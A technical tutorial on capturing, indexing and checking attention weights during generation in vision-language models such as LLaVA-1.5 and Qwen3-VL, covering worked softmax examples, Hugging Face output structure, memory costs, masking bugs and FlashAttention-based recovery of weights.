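# Storing and Visualising Attention Weights During Generation in Large Vision-Language Models

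## Attention weights in a model that reads images and writes text

A large vision-language model (LVLM) is a language model that takes an image and text as input and writes text. It is normally a transformer, a neural network built around an operation called attention. For each position in its input, the network computes how strongly to draw on the other positions, as numbers between 0 and 1 called attention weights. Some positions stand for parts of the image, so a programmer can save the weights while the model writes its answer and overlay them on the image, with larger weights shown brighter. Whether the overlay shows which parts of the image the model used depends on what the weights are and where in the model they arise.

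In *LVLM-Interpret*, Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024) asked LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open LVLM, about a photograph: "What colour is the man's shirt?" The model answered, "The man's shirt is yellow." When they repainted the shirt purple or green, the answer changed to match.

### From photograph to tokens

A language model represents each piece of text, or token, as a vector (a list of numbers), so the image must also be converted into vectors. LLaVA-1.5 crops the photograph to a square and resizes it to 336×336 pixels, the resolution that *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced for this model. It then cuts the square into patches of 14×14 pixels. This makes (336/14)² = 576 patches, 24 to a side, by the arithmetic that Dai, Lee and colleagues give for encoders of this kind in *NVLM* (2024).

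A vision encoder, a separate transformer trained beforehand on pairs of images and captions, turns the patches into 576 vectors. A small connector network converts these to the width of the language model's word vectors, producing the image tokens. As *Imp* (2024) describes, the model joins the image tokens to the vectors for the question and then writes its response token by token.

Each image token keeps its place in the 24×24 grid, so attention weights can be drawn as a picture. But every patch can draw on every other inside the vision encoder, so the token at the shirt's position may also carry information about the rest of the scene. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested how much of an object's information stays at its own position. They used photographs with one small target object and replaced its image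 tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576, with an average vector. This removed the object's name from LLaVA-1.5's description in 72 per cent of the cases where the model had originally named it. Replacing 40 random tokens did so in 2 per cent. Position in the grid is therefore a fair guide to content, at least for small, distinct objects.

Other LVLMs use different grids. Qwen3-VL accepts images at their native resolution, and its connector compresses each 2×2 block of encoder features into one image token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) uses the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL's predecessor, and reports 1,156 tokens for a 952×952-pixel image, which works out to 28×28 pixels per token. An attention map can't show finer detail than the model's token grid, even if a program smooths it for display.

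### One row, worked by hand

Inside the language model, attention starts by multiplying the vector at each position by three learned matrices. The products are a query, a key and a value. The model compares a position's query with the keys of the positions open to it, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value it takes over. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the operation its standard form:

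A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M), output = AV

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per position, and d is the number of entries in each query or key. The scores in QKᵀ are the dot products of every query with every key. Vaswani and his co-authors divided the scores by √d because dot products tend to grow with d, and they suspected that very large scores leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from. The softmax raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides the result by the row's total, so the weights in a row are never negative and sum to 1.

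The mask M adds 0 where a position may attend to another and minus infinity where it may not, which makes that weight exactly 0. Language models use a causal mask, which prevents each position from attending to later ones.

The example sequence has four tokens: an image token from the shirt, an image token from the wall behind the man, and the words "colour" and "shirt". Here d is 4, so √d is 2. The table calculates the attention row for the last token, which has no masked entries. The final column repeats the calculation with only the score of the word "shirt" changed, from 2 to 6.

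| Token | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Exponential | Weight | Weight after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image token, shirt | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Image token, wall | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| "colour" | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| "shirt" | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

The exponentials in the first calculation add up to 13.83, and 7.39/13.83 gives the 0.53 for the shirt patch. In the second calculation the total is 31.19, so the shirt patch loses more than half its weight although its own score has not changed. The row must sum to 1, so the extra weight on the word comes from the other entries. Because each attention weight is a share of this fixed total, a patch can grow darker on a map when only the score of a text token has changed.

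The ratio between the two image tokens' weights stays at about 2.7 to 1, while their combined share of the row drops from 73 to 32 per cent. A program that draws only the image part of the row, and scales it so that the strongest patch is always fully bright, would produce identical pictures in the two cases.

The output AV is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. For simplicity, suppose each value is a single number: 10 for the shirt patch, 2 for the wall, 4 for "colour" and 0 for "shirt". The output is then 6.03 before the change and 2.67 after it. After the change, the word "shirt" has 64 per cent of the weight, but because its value is 0, it affects the output only by reducing the weight left for the other values. The size of a contribution therefore depends on the value as well as the weight.

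The mask limits which tokens the earlier rows can attend to. The shirt patch is first in the sequence, so it can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1. The wall patch divides its weight between the two image tokens. Neither patch can attend to the words, so when the image precedes the question, the model computes the same image tokens whatever the user asks, and any selection of the relevant part of the picture has to happen in the text rows. Some models relax the mask. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that in Gemma 3 the tokens of one image can attend to each other in both directions, but they still cannot attend to a question that follows the image.

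### Layers, heads and the writing of the answer

Each such matrix A belongs to one head in one layer. Heads are attention computations that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight, arguing that a single head would average away differences between the kinds of information it gathers. The layer combines the outputs of its heads, adds the result to the vector at each position, and passes it through a small network and then to the next layer. The language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 such layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), and the vision encoder has another 24, whose attention weights do not appear in a map of the language model. Displaying the model's attention therefore requires choosing a layer and a head, or a way of averaging over them.

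Depth also changes what the weights refer to. In the first layer, a weight on the wall patch applies to the encoder's output for that patch. Twenty layers later, the vector at the same position also contains information from the earlier positions it attended to, but the attention map still shows the weight on the wall patch.

Generation has two phases, prefill and decoding. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. If the prompt has 576 image tokens and 24 text tokens, every head in every layer computes a 600 × 600 matrix of attention weights, with zeros above the diagonal because of the mask. The model uses the last row to predict the first answer token, "The". In each decoding step, the model processes only the newest token and predicts the next. It still needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, but later tokens cannot change these, so it computes them once and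 keeps them in the KV cache. Each decoding step therefore adds only one row per head and layer, with 601 weights in the first step, 602 in the second, and so on. The plain implementation, called eager attention, writes the weights to memory, while faster programs called fused kernels never store them.

The weights used to predict a token are in the row whose query belongs to the previous token, so it is easy to match weights to the wrong word. Assuming for simplicity that each word is one token, the model predicts "yellow" in the step that processes "is", and the weights used for that prediction are in the row for "is". The row for "yellow" is computed one step later and is used to predict the word after it.

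### Two ways to connect words and image

LLaVA and the Qwen-VL family put image tokens and text tokens in one sequence. Böhle and colleagues call this the dominant approach, and *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) describes the field in the same way. In such a model, the weights that link words to the image are the block of the matrix A where the rows of the text tokens meet the columns of the image tokens. Each row's weights sum to 1 across image and text tokens, as in the worked row, so more weight on the image leaves less for the text.

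Other models keep the image out of the text sequence and use separate cross-attention layers, in which the queries come from the text and the keys and values from the image. Flamingo was an early model of this type. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes another, Meta's vision version of Llama 3, which has a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer. The entire attention matrix of a cross-attention layer links text to image, and each row sums to 1 over the image alone, even when the image is irrelevant to the word. How much the image affects the text depends on the size of the layer's output and, in models like Flamingo, on a learned gate that scales it. Attention maps from the two designs are not comparable, because a low total weight on the image can be informative in LLaVA but cannot occur in a cross-attention layer.

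Cross-attention uses less compute and memory than the single-sequence design because the image tokens do not pass through the language model's layers or take up space in its KV cache. In a streaming-video test by Böhle and colleagues, it needed about a fifth as much memory. Cross-attention models have tended to do worse at reading charts and documents, although the gap narrowed to a few percentage points on most benchmarks when both designs had the same training.

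Besides placing image tokens in the input sequence, Qwen3-VL adds features from intermediate layers of the vision encoder to those tokens in the first three layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of recolouring one object in a photograph, supplying the new version at only one of these entry points and asking for the object's colour. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, 65 to 74 per cent of the answers followed a change at the input, and none followed a change at the later entry points. In DeepStack, an older model that also adds image features at deeper layers, 5 per cent followed a change at the input and 63 per cent followed a later one. Qwen3-VL's answer to a question about a shirt's colour therefore seems to depend on the image tokens supplied at the input. This may not hold for other questions.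 Conflicting later features switched 20 per cent of the 32B model's answers about the direction of stripes, and 81 per cent after the researchers mildly blurred the image at the input.

### What a viewer may want to know

Suppose the attention row used to generate "yellow" is bright over the man's shirt. The map shows that the model read from the shirt in the chosen heads and layers. A viewer may well conclude that the answer depended on the shirt, but the model might have written "yellow" even with the shirt covered, guessing from the rest of the scene or from the wording. The answer's correctness has to be checked against the photograph, because a model can read from the right place and still name the wrong colour.

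An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's output, and plausible if it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Word-by-word attention pictures began with image captioning in *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015), which computed weights over a 14×14 grid for each word of a caption and enlarged them over the photograph. The paper reported that the alignments matched human intuition very strongly, which is a finding about plausibility.

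Testing whether attention weights are faithful requires an experiment, and researchers have long disputed whether they are. One way to test this is to change the image. In a deletion test, the researcher covers the region that a map highlights and checks whether the answer changes more often than when a random region is covered. Repainting the shirt, a similar test, showed that the answer depended on the shirt's colour, but not which weights had carried the information.

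The other way, called attention knockout, is to leave the image alone and block a connection inside the model. The researcher sets chosen entries of the mask M to minus infinity, in chosen layers, and measures the effect on the output. Because the row must still sum to 1, a knockout always strengthens some other connection as well. In the first version of the worked row, for example, blocking the shirt patch raises the wall's weight from 0.20 to 0.42.

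Neo and colleagues applied both kinds of intervention to LLaVA-1.5, using the same 100 questions about objects in photographs. When they replaced the image tokens of the object and its immediate neighbours, 87 per cent of the correct answers became wrong. When they kept those tokens but blocked the last position from attending to them in all layers, performance fell by only about a third. Blocking in layers 1 to 10 alone did not change performance, and blocking in layers 15 to 24 reduced it by 18 per cent. The two interventions are not strictly equivalent, but the most likely reason for the gap is that much of the information reached the last position indirectly, through other tokens that had attended to the object earlier. A map of the last row of attention weights does not show this indirect route.

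## Storing every attention weight while LLaVA-1.5 answers

The simplest way to capture attention weights is to have the software that runs the model return them. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version with 7 billion parameters, runs in transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library. The library's generate() function generates an answer token by token and can also return every attention weight the language model computed.

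The user has to choose eager attention when loading the model. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists several implementations that perform the same computation at different speeds. The default, SDPA (scaled dot product attention), is a PyTorch function that picks the fastest method available on the hardware. Eager attention is slower, but it leaves the weights in memory, so the library can return them. The user can choose eager attention for the language model alone and leave the vision encoder on SDPA. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5*, version 5 of the library keeps an eager implementation in each model's own file, so the same method should work for many newer open models.

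The code below loads the model, generates an answer and reads the image part of one attention row. The variable `inputs` holds the prepared photograph and question, and `t`, `layer` and `head` are indices that start at 0.

```python
model = LlavaForConditionalGeneration.from_pretrained(
    "llava-hf/llava-1.5-7b-hf", attn_implementation="eager")

out = model.generate(**inputs, max_new_tokens=100, do_sample=False,
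    return_dict_in_generate=True, output_attentions=True)

image_columns = (inputs["input_ids"][0]
    == model.config.image_token_index).nonzero().squeeze()

row = out.attentions[t][layer][0, head, -1, image_columns]
```

### The structure that generate() returns

Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, part of the documentation for version 5.9 of the library, defines `attentions` as a tuple (a fixed list) with one element for each generated token. Each element is another tuple, with one array of numbers for each layer of the language model. Each array has four dimensions, labelled `batch_size`, `num_heads`, `generated_length` and `sequence_length`. For a single question to LLaVA-1.5-7B, `batch_size` is 1 and `num_heads` is 32.

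The last dimension counts the columns, one for each token that the model can attend to. The third counts the rows, and its label is misleading. The first element, which holds the weights from prefill, has one row for each token in the prompt, and every later element, which holds the weights from one decoding step, has only one row. In *Customizing GenerationMixin to output attentions*, a forum thread about the text model BART, a helper correctly explained that the model reuses cached results but wrongly expected a square matrix at every step. A user would get square matrices at every step only by turning the cache off, and most of each matrix would then repeat the previous one.

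Suppose the prompt has 576 image tokens and 64 text tokens, and the model answers "The man's shirt is yellow." If each word were one token, every head in every layer would return the following:

| Element | Rows × columns | Query of the last row | Token produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 × 640 | last token of the prompt | "The" |
| 1 | 1 × 641 | "The" | "man's" |
| 2 | 1 × 642 | "man's" | "shirt" |
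| 3 | 1 × 643 | "shirt" | "is" |
| 4 | 1 × 644 | "is" | "yellow" |
| 5 | 1 × 645 | "yellow" | full stop |
| 6 | 1 × 646 | full stop | end marker |

The model stops once it produces the end marker, so it never processes that token, and the token has no row. An answer of 100 tokens, including the end marker, therefore produces one square matrix and 99 single rows.

The structure is harder to read under beam search, which develops several candidate answers side by side and keeps the best. The first dimension then has a slot for each candidate, and neighbouring tokens in the final answer may come from different slots. Hugging Face provides `beam_indices` for tracing each token back to its slot. The code above does not use beam search, because `generate()` follows a single candidate unless `num_beams` is set above 1. With one candidate, `do_sample=False` makes the model choose the highest-scoring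 token at each step.

### Which row belongs to which word

Element `t` contains the weights the model used to produce generated token `t`, counting from 0. The weights used to produce "yellow" are therefore in element 4, where the query token is "is".

A user can easily match words to the wrong maps in two ways. One is to set element 0 aside as "the prompt" and pair element 1 with "The", which moves every map along by one word. The other is to join all the rows into one large matrix, label each row with its query token, and look up the row labelled "yellow". Both mistakes match "yellow" to element 5, which the model used to produce the full stop.

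The output can contain more tokens than there are attention elements, which can add to the confusion. In *What the tokens are cross attentions output for?*, a user of the text model T5 counted 35 output tokens but only 34 attention elements and asked which token was missing. Another user gave the likely answer, the start token, which the model receives and does not generate. With LLaVA-1.5 the difference is much larger because the sequence that generate() returns begins with the whole prompt, which is 640 tokens long. After the user removes the prompt, the remaining tokens match the attention elements one to one.

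The index `-1` in the last line of the code selects the last row of the array. In element 0, this is the row for the final prompt token. Each later element has only one row, so the same line works for every word of the answer. A word that the tokenizer splits into several tokens has one row for each token.

### Finding the image among the columns

A LLaVA-1.5 prompt consists of a user label, an image placeholder, the question, and an assistant label. According to Hugging Face's *LLaVa*, the program that prepares the input replaces the placeholder with one copy per image token. Each copy has the token number 32000 by default, and the model later replaces the copies with the 576 image tokens. The image columns are therefore the positions where that number appears in the prompt. They stay the same throughout the answer because new tokens are added at the end. They start after column 0 because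 the user label comes before the image.

Older versions of the library left one placeholder in the prompt and expanded it inside the model. Code from that time typically finds the placeholder and counts 576 positions from there, which still works. But in those versions, a question word's position in the prompt is 575 lower than its column in the attention matrix, so a user who looks up the word by its prompt position gets an image patch. A user can detect this mismatch by comparing the length of the prompt with the number of columns in the matrix, which would be 65 and 640 for the example prompt.

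The vision encoder produces one extra vector that summarises the whole image, and LLaVA-1.5 drops it by default. If a user keeps it, there are 577 image columns, and the extra one has no place in the 24×24 grid. When several questions run as a batch, Hugging Face recommends padding the shorter prompts on the left, so the image starts at a different column in each. Searching each prompt for the placeholder number finds the image columns. The result is 576 numbers in grid order, which can be converted to a heat map.

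### What the weights cost in memory

At half precision, each attention weight takes 2 bytes. Prefill produces 32 layers × 32 heads × 640 rows × 640 columns of weights, which take 0.84 GB. Each of the 99 decoding steps then adds one row per head in every layer, and the rows grow from 641 to 739 weights. These rows total 68,310 weights per head and take another 0.14 GB. The table shows what a user could keep from this 100-token answer.

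| Weights kept | Size | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.98 GB | None |
| Everything except the zeros above the diagonal | 0.56 GB | None |
| Only the 100 rows that produced tokens | 0.14 GB | How the prompt tokens attended to the image and to each other |
| Only the image columns of those rows | 118 MB | Which text tokens received the remaining weight |
| The same, averaged over the heads | 3.7 MB | Differences between heads |

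Dropping the other prompt rows saves the most space of any single step, but it removes the evidence about indirect routes, such as those suggested by Neo and colleagues' blocking experiment. If such a route runs through the question tokens, its weights are in the discarded rows. Methods that trace attention from layer to layer also need these rows.

Keeping only the image columns loses less information. Each full row sums to 1, so the user can still calculate the total weight on text if they store the image weights without rescaling them. They can't tell how much of that total went to the question, the answer so far or the first token of the prompt.

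Averaging over heads can hide what a viewer is looking for. If one head puts 0.64 of its weight on the shirt patch and the other 31 put none there, the average is 0.02, the same as if all 32 heads gave the patch 0.02. If a user is unsure which heads matter, it is better to keep them separate, since this takes only 118 MB for an answer.

These savings reduce disk use, but generate() still holds all the attention weights in memory until the answer is complete. Lowering peak memory use requires code that discards the weights as each layer produces them, usually with hooks. The peak is manageable in this example because the attention weights take up 0.98 GB, compared with about 14 GB for the model's parameters.

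Long prompts need far more storage, because the number of attention weights computed during prefill grows with the square of the prompt length. In a model with the same number of layers and heads, a prompt of 10,000 tokens would need about 205 GB. Nine images of 952×952 pixels would reach that length, at the 1,156 tokens per image that Böhle and colleagues report for the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL.

### When asking for the weights changes the model

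A bug in version 5 of the library stopped CLIP, the vision encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, from returning any attention weights when a user requested them. *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* corrected it. An earlier bug was harder to notice because the library returned a complete set of plausible numbers even though the model was no longer working normally.

The earlier bug arose in the library's SDPA code. When all the sequences in a batch had the same length, the library left out the explicit mask, because PyTorch can enforce the causal rule itself in SDPA. But SDPA cannot return attention weights, so when a user requested them, the library switched to the eager code, which applies only the mask it receives. Without a mask, every prompt token could attend to the tokens after it.

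Pull request 30652 (a proposed change to shared code), titled *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True*, made the library supply the mask whenever a user asks for the weights. Its contributors corrected the Llama code, then applied the fix to Cohere, Gemma, DBRX, OLMo and JetMoe. They also added tests that compare SDPA's output with eager attention's when a user requests the weights.

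LLaVA-1.5 is built on a fine-tuned Llama, so the bug also matters for old attention maps of LVLMs. Without the mask, image tokens can attend to the question that follows them, so a map of the prefill could show their attention changing with the question, which the mask normally prevents. The rows from the decoding steps would look normal, since the newest token has no later tokens to attend to. But from the second layer on, they would use keys and values that the model had computed without a mask.

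One user ran into what looks like the same bug with Llama 2. The user gave the model the prompt "Cats chase dogs", requested the weights from generate(), and printed the first head of the first layer. The six-by-six matrix should have had only zeros above the diagonal, so its first row should have been a 1 followed by five zeros. Instead, the first row was 0.35, 0.20, 0.04, 0.12, 0.03 and 0.26. The user had loaded the model without choosing eager attention and had given it a single prompt with no padding. These conditions trigger the bug, so it is the most likely cause.

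Choosing eager attention from the start avoids that switch, but the mask can still go missing in current versions. Users can register their own attention function, for example one that saves weights, but the library passes no mask unless they also register a function that builds it. *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions* (2026) reports this mistake from its contributor's recent project, where the model "starts to cheat" because it can read tokens it is supposed to predict. The change added a warning to the documentation but did not alter the behaviour.

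A mask supplied by hand, as in an attention knockout, needs 0 for permitted positions and minus infinity for blocked ones. Hugging Face warns against using 1 and 0 instead, an easy mistake because other masks in the library do use those values. Adding 1 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 2.7, so the incorrect mask would favour the permitted positions without excluding the others.

### A pass over the prompt is not an answer

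A user can also call the model directly, without generate(), and request the weights from that single pass. The result has a simpler structure, which Hugging Face's *Model outputs* describes as one square matrix per head for each layer. If the input is only the prompt, these are the prefill weights, and only the last row of each matrix relates to producing an answer token.

The forum thread *[Discussion] Validating Attention Map Visualization for Visual Fading in LLaVA-1.5* shows how easy this is to miss. A user suspected that the deeper layers of LLaVA-1.5 stop attending to the image and rely on language habits, which would make the model describe things that aren't in the image. The user ran one pass over the prompt "Describe this image in detail." and compared layers 0 and 27. Attention from text to image was strong in layer 0 and almost absent in layer 27.

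The rows after the image belonged to the question and the assistant label. A reply described them as the assistant's continuation, but the model had not yet written anything. The comparison therefore showed how the model had processed the instruction, but could not show whether it later ignored the image while writing its description. Testing that would require the rows from generate(), or a recomputation that includes the finished answer.

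Another suggestion in the thread was to measure attention from text to image using the rows of the tokens before the image. The causal mask prevents those tokens from attending to the image, so the total is 0 in every layer and would have confirmed the suspicion whatever the model did. The thread also proposed averaging these rows with the later ones, which pulls the average down.

The user's colour scale may have made the deep layers look emptier than they were, because it started at 0.0001 and showed any smaller weight as background. If all 576 image tokens had weights just under that threshold, together they would receive nearly 6 per cent of the row's attention. The sum of the weights on the image tokens is a better measure of how much attention the image receives than the darkness of the plot.

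### Checking the stored weights

These faults are easy to test for, and the tests are best run on the full matrices, before discarding any columns or averaging over heads.

Every row should sum to 1, because the library returns the weights after the softmax. Rounding causes deviations of up to about 0.0005 for weights in the 16-bit format float16 and about 0.004 in bfloat16, which keeps fewer digits. Adding the weights in 32-bit precision avoids introducing further error. A larger deviation usually means that some columns are missing or that the numbers are not attention weights. All the rows of the faulty Llama 2 matrix sum to 1, so this test does not detect a missing mask.

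A model with a missing causal mask puts attention weight on future tokens. In the prefill matrix, every entry above the diagonal should be exactly 0 in every layer and head. Decoding rows alone cannot reveal the problem because they contain no future tokens. Models with a relaxed mask, such as Gemma 3, need an exception for the block where image tokens attend to each other.

Finally, capturing the weights should not change the output. To check this, the user can run the same prompt once with the default settings and once with eager attention and stored weights, choosing the highest-scoring token at each step to avoid randomness. The two answers should normally be identical, but they can occasionally differ even when nothing is wrong, because the two implementations round differently and this can change the choice between tokens with nearly equal scores. Comparing the scores themselves is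 safer, and `generate()` returns them when the user sets `output_logits=True`. The scores for the first answer token should agree closely. A large difference means that the stored weights come from a different computation than the one that normally produces the answer.

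## Capturing weights when fast attention code never stores them

Eager attention can return its weights because it writes the whole attention matrix to memory before multiplying it by the values. Most current LVLMs do not do this by default. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) report that these models mostly use FlashAttention or one of its variants, in their paper on *HAP*, a method for discarding image tokens. FlashAttention carries out all the steps of attention in a single GPU program, called a fused kernel, and never holds a complete attention matrix to return.

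### Why there is no matrix to return

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) is based on the observation that moving numbers in and out of memory takes more time than the arithmetic. An A100 GPU has 40 to 80 GB of main memory, which it reads at 1.5 to 2 TB per second. Each of its 108 processors has 192 KB of on-chip memory, which is about ten times as fast. Eager attention writes the scores to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the weights, and reads those back to multiply them by the values. For the 640-token LLaVA-1.5 prompt, one head's matrix takes 0.8 MB, about four times what one processor's on-chip memory can hold.

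FlashAttention loads a small block of keys and values at a time, computes the scores on the chip and adds the result to a running output. In a test on GPT-2, this cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, although the GPU did 13 per cent more arithmetic.

The softmax makes this difficult, because no weight is final until the total for the whole row is known. FlashAttention therefore keeps two extra numbers for each row: the largest score so far, m, and the sum of the exponentials measured relative to it, ℓ. In the version that Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, describes, each new block of scores s and values v updates these numbers and the running output o:

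m_new = max(m_old, largest s in the block)

ℓ_new = e^(m_old − m_new) · ℓ_old + Σ e^(s − m_new)

o_new = e^(m_old − m_new) · o_old + Σ e^(s − m_new) · v

After the last block, the output is o/ℓ. The changed version of the row about the man's shirt can serve as a test. Its scaled scores are 2 for the shirt patch, 1 for the wall, 0 for "colour" and 3 for the word "shirt", and the corresponding values are 10, 2, 4 and 0. The table shows them processed as two blocks of two.

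| | After the two image tokens | After the two words |
|---|---|---|
| Largest score, m | 2 | 3 |
| Sum, ℓ | 1 + 0.368 = 1.368 | 0.368 × 1.368 + 0.050 + 1 = 1.553 |
| Running output, o | 10 + 0.368 × 2 = 10.736 | 0.368 × 10.736 + 0.050 × 4 + 0 = 4.149 |

The output is 4.149/1.553 = 2.67, the same as before. The method is exact apart from rounding, because the factor 0.368, or e^(2 − 3), corrects everything the first block contributed. After the first block, the shirt patch's weight would have been 1/1.368, or 0.73, but its final weight is 0.24. By the time the kernel has computed the total, it has already discarded the patch's score, so it would have to go over the keys a second time to return the weights.

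### Recovering a weight from the log-sum-exp

Besides the output, FlashAttention-2 writes one number per row to memory, the log-sum-exp L = m + ln ℓ. In the example, L is 3 + ln 1.553 = 3.44. A program can compute the score s from a query and a key, then use L to recover the weight as e^(s − L). For the shirt patch, this is e^(2 − 3.44) = 0.24. Without L, the program would have to compute every score in the row to find the total.

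For the 640-token prompt, these numbers take up 2.6 MB across all heads and layers at 4 bytes each, compared with 0.84 GB for the matrices. Training already depends on this kind of recovery. Dao and colleagues save the row statistics in the forward pass and rebuild the weights block by block to compute gradients.

Researchers have since used the log-sum-exp to summarise the attention matrix without storing it. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) adds up e^(s − L) over all queries to find how much attention each key received in total, and *Sparse Attention for Video Generation Acceleration via Growing Sparsity and Reduced Search* (2026) uses it to judge which blocks of the attention matrix matter in a video model.

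### Using standard attention only where it is needed

A simpler solution is to use the fused kernel for only part of the work. Prefill takes most of the memory because every prompt token has a row. A program can process all but the last prompt token with fast code, switch to eager attention, and process the last prompt token and the answer. This captures every row that produced an answer token. In Hugging Face's library, `set_attn_implementation` switches between implementations without reloading the model.

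The loss of speed may be modest even without such a mixture. *VisConf* (2026) compared eager attention with FlashAttention-2 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, replaying the same stored answers to 120 questions so that both processed identical tokens. With 8 or 16 candidate answers per question, the median running times were within 1 per cent of each other. With 32 candidates, eager attention with capture took 18 per cent longer. The model was small, and longer prompts could widen the gap.

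In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) present vStream, a system that displays maps while a model is still writing. They tested it on four LVLMs that write out long reasoning before answering: Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, MiMo-VL-7B and Cosmos-Reason1-7B. At each decoding step, vStream caches the newest token's attention weights on the image tokens in float16. It detects the end of each reasoning step from punctuation, line breaks and special markers, then averages the weights over the tokens of that step and over regions of the image.

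Suppose a model with 28 layers of 28 heads writes 2,000 tokens about an image with 1,000 image tokens. The cached weights would take 3.1 GB. Averaging them over 100 reasoning steps and 50 regions would reduce this to 8 MB, but the system could no longer recover the attention map for a single word.

The paper describes using standard attention in "cross-modal layers" and FlashAttention in text-only layers. But all four models put image and text tokens in one sequence, so they have no text-only layers. vStream most likely uses standard attention in the layers it captures and FlashAttention elsewhere. The paper is also unclear about which layers vStream captures. The main formula uses every head in every layer, one appendix passage mentions only the last layer, and another prioritises layers 11 to 20. The choice of layers affects the computational overhead, because captured layers can't use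 the fused kernel.

### What vStream predicts from the weights

vStream does not display the cached weights directly. It uses them to predict an attention knockout: how far the log-probability of the model's text would fall if no position could attend to a given region, in any layer or head. The prediction is a weighted sum. For each head, vStream takes the average attention from the reasoning step to the region, multiplies it by a number learned for that head, and adds up the results.

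To learn these numbers, Kang and colleagues divided each training image into 16 to 128 regions with DINOv3, a separate vision model. They blocked 32 random combinations of regions and measured the effect of each. Training an estimator took about 2,000 examples and around 4.5 hours on one GPU, and each LVLM needs its own. The blocking also stopped the question tokens from attending to the blocked regions, so the measured effects include the regions' indirect influence through those tokens.

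The table gives the averages for Qwen3-VL. AttnLRP and token activation maps are slower methods that use more of the model's internal computation. The rank correlation compares each method's ordering of the regions with the regions' measured effects. The last column gives the fall in log-probability when the researchers blocked a method's five highest-scoring regions.

| Method | Seconds per 10 tokens | Rank correlation | Fall in log-probability |
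|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.010 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Average attention | 0.020 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Input gradients | 2.80 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| AttnLRP | 2.60 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Token activation maps | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| vStream | 0.024 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

vStream was about as accurate as the best slow methods and roughly 80 to 117 times faster. It was also much more accurate than the average attention weights, so the weights do contain information about causal effects that a plain average loses. The correlations themselves are hard to interpret, however. Random scores should have a rank correlation of about 0 with the true effects, and here they reach 0.31. The fall in log-probability separates the methods more clearly.

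Computing the scores in a background process adds little delay, and a map can appear as the model begins its next reasoning step. The times in the table cover only the attribution and exclude the slowdown from replacing the fused kernel with standard attention. Dividing each new image into regions takes another 45 milliseconds.

Accuracy also depends on how well the training material matches the material being tested. An estimator trained only on mathematics questions reached a correlation of 0.54 on documents, compared with 0.70 for one trained on documents. Kang and colleagues used only correct answers for training and warn that the estimates may be less reliable when the model's reasoning is wrong, which is when a user is most likely to want an attention map.

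The finest detail in a vStream map comes from DINOv3, not Qwen3-VL. The estimator gives one score per region, and vStream distributes it over the patches using DINOv3's own attention. A brighter edge on the shirt may therefore reflect DINOv3's attention rather than Qwen3-VL's.

### Recomputing one head after the fact

It is also possible to leave the fused kernel alone and compute the missing weights afterwards. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, did this to stop a robot arm from hitting things. They worked with π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction as an LVLM does but produces movements instead of text. Their safety filter, KNOWS, has to know which object the arm is reaching for, because it treats every other object as an obstacle. It gets this from one attention head in four steps:

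1. While the model runs normally, hooks (functions that run whenever a chosen part of the model runs) copy the vectors that enter each attention module.
2. Once the model has produced its movements, the program selects one layer. It multiplies the vectors of the action tokens by that layer's query matrix and the vectors of one camera's image tokens by its key matrix.
3. It applies the model's position encoding to both, using their original positions in the sequence, and pairs each query head with the right key head, since several query heads can share one.
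4. It computes the scores and applies the softmax, which gives the attention from the actions to the image.

This took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 243 milliseconds for the model's own computation. The filter took 49.3 milliseconds in total, most of it spent tracking the objects and correcting the movement. This was just within the 50 milliseconds available at 20 movements per second.

With KNOWS, the arm hit something in 27 per cent of episodes on average when obstacles moved, compared with 71 per cent for a filter that fixed the obstacle's position at the start. KNOWS also updated the positions of all objects at every step, so the improvement does not show how accurate the attention head was.

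The recomputed weights differ from the model's because step 4 applies the softmax to one camera's image tokens alone. They therefore sum to 1 even if the model gave most of its attention to other tokens. The two versions of the shirt row, for example, would become identical. This matters when a viewer compares words or a program averages several rows, because a row with little attention on the image counts as much as one with a lot. It does little harm when a program only compares objects within one map. Including all the keys in the softmax, or using the stored log-sum-exp, gives the correct weights.

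Park and colleagues used layer 12, head 3 for every group of tasks because it put the most attention on the relevant object in four trial episodes, all from one group. This assumes that the head keeps the same role when the task and the scene change, and that no other head becomes more informative. As a safeguard, KNOWS treats everything as an obstacle when the two highest-scoring objects are too close. The assumption is riskier in an LVLM because users ask more varied questions. A head that follows the named object may be uninformative when the user asks about the weather in a photograph.

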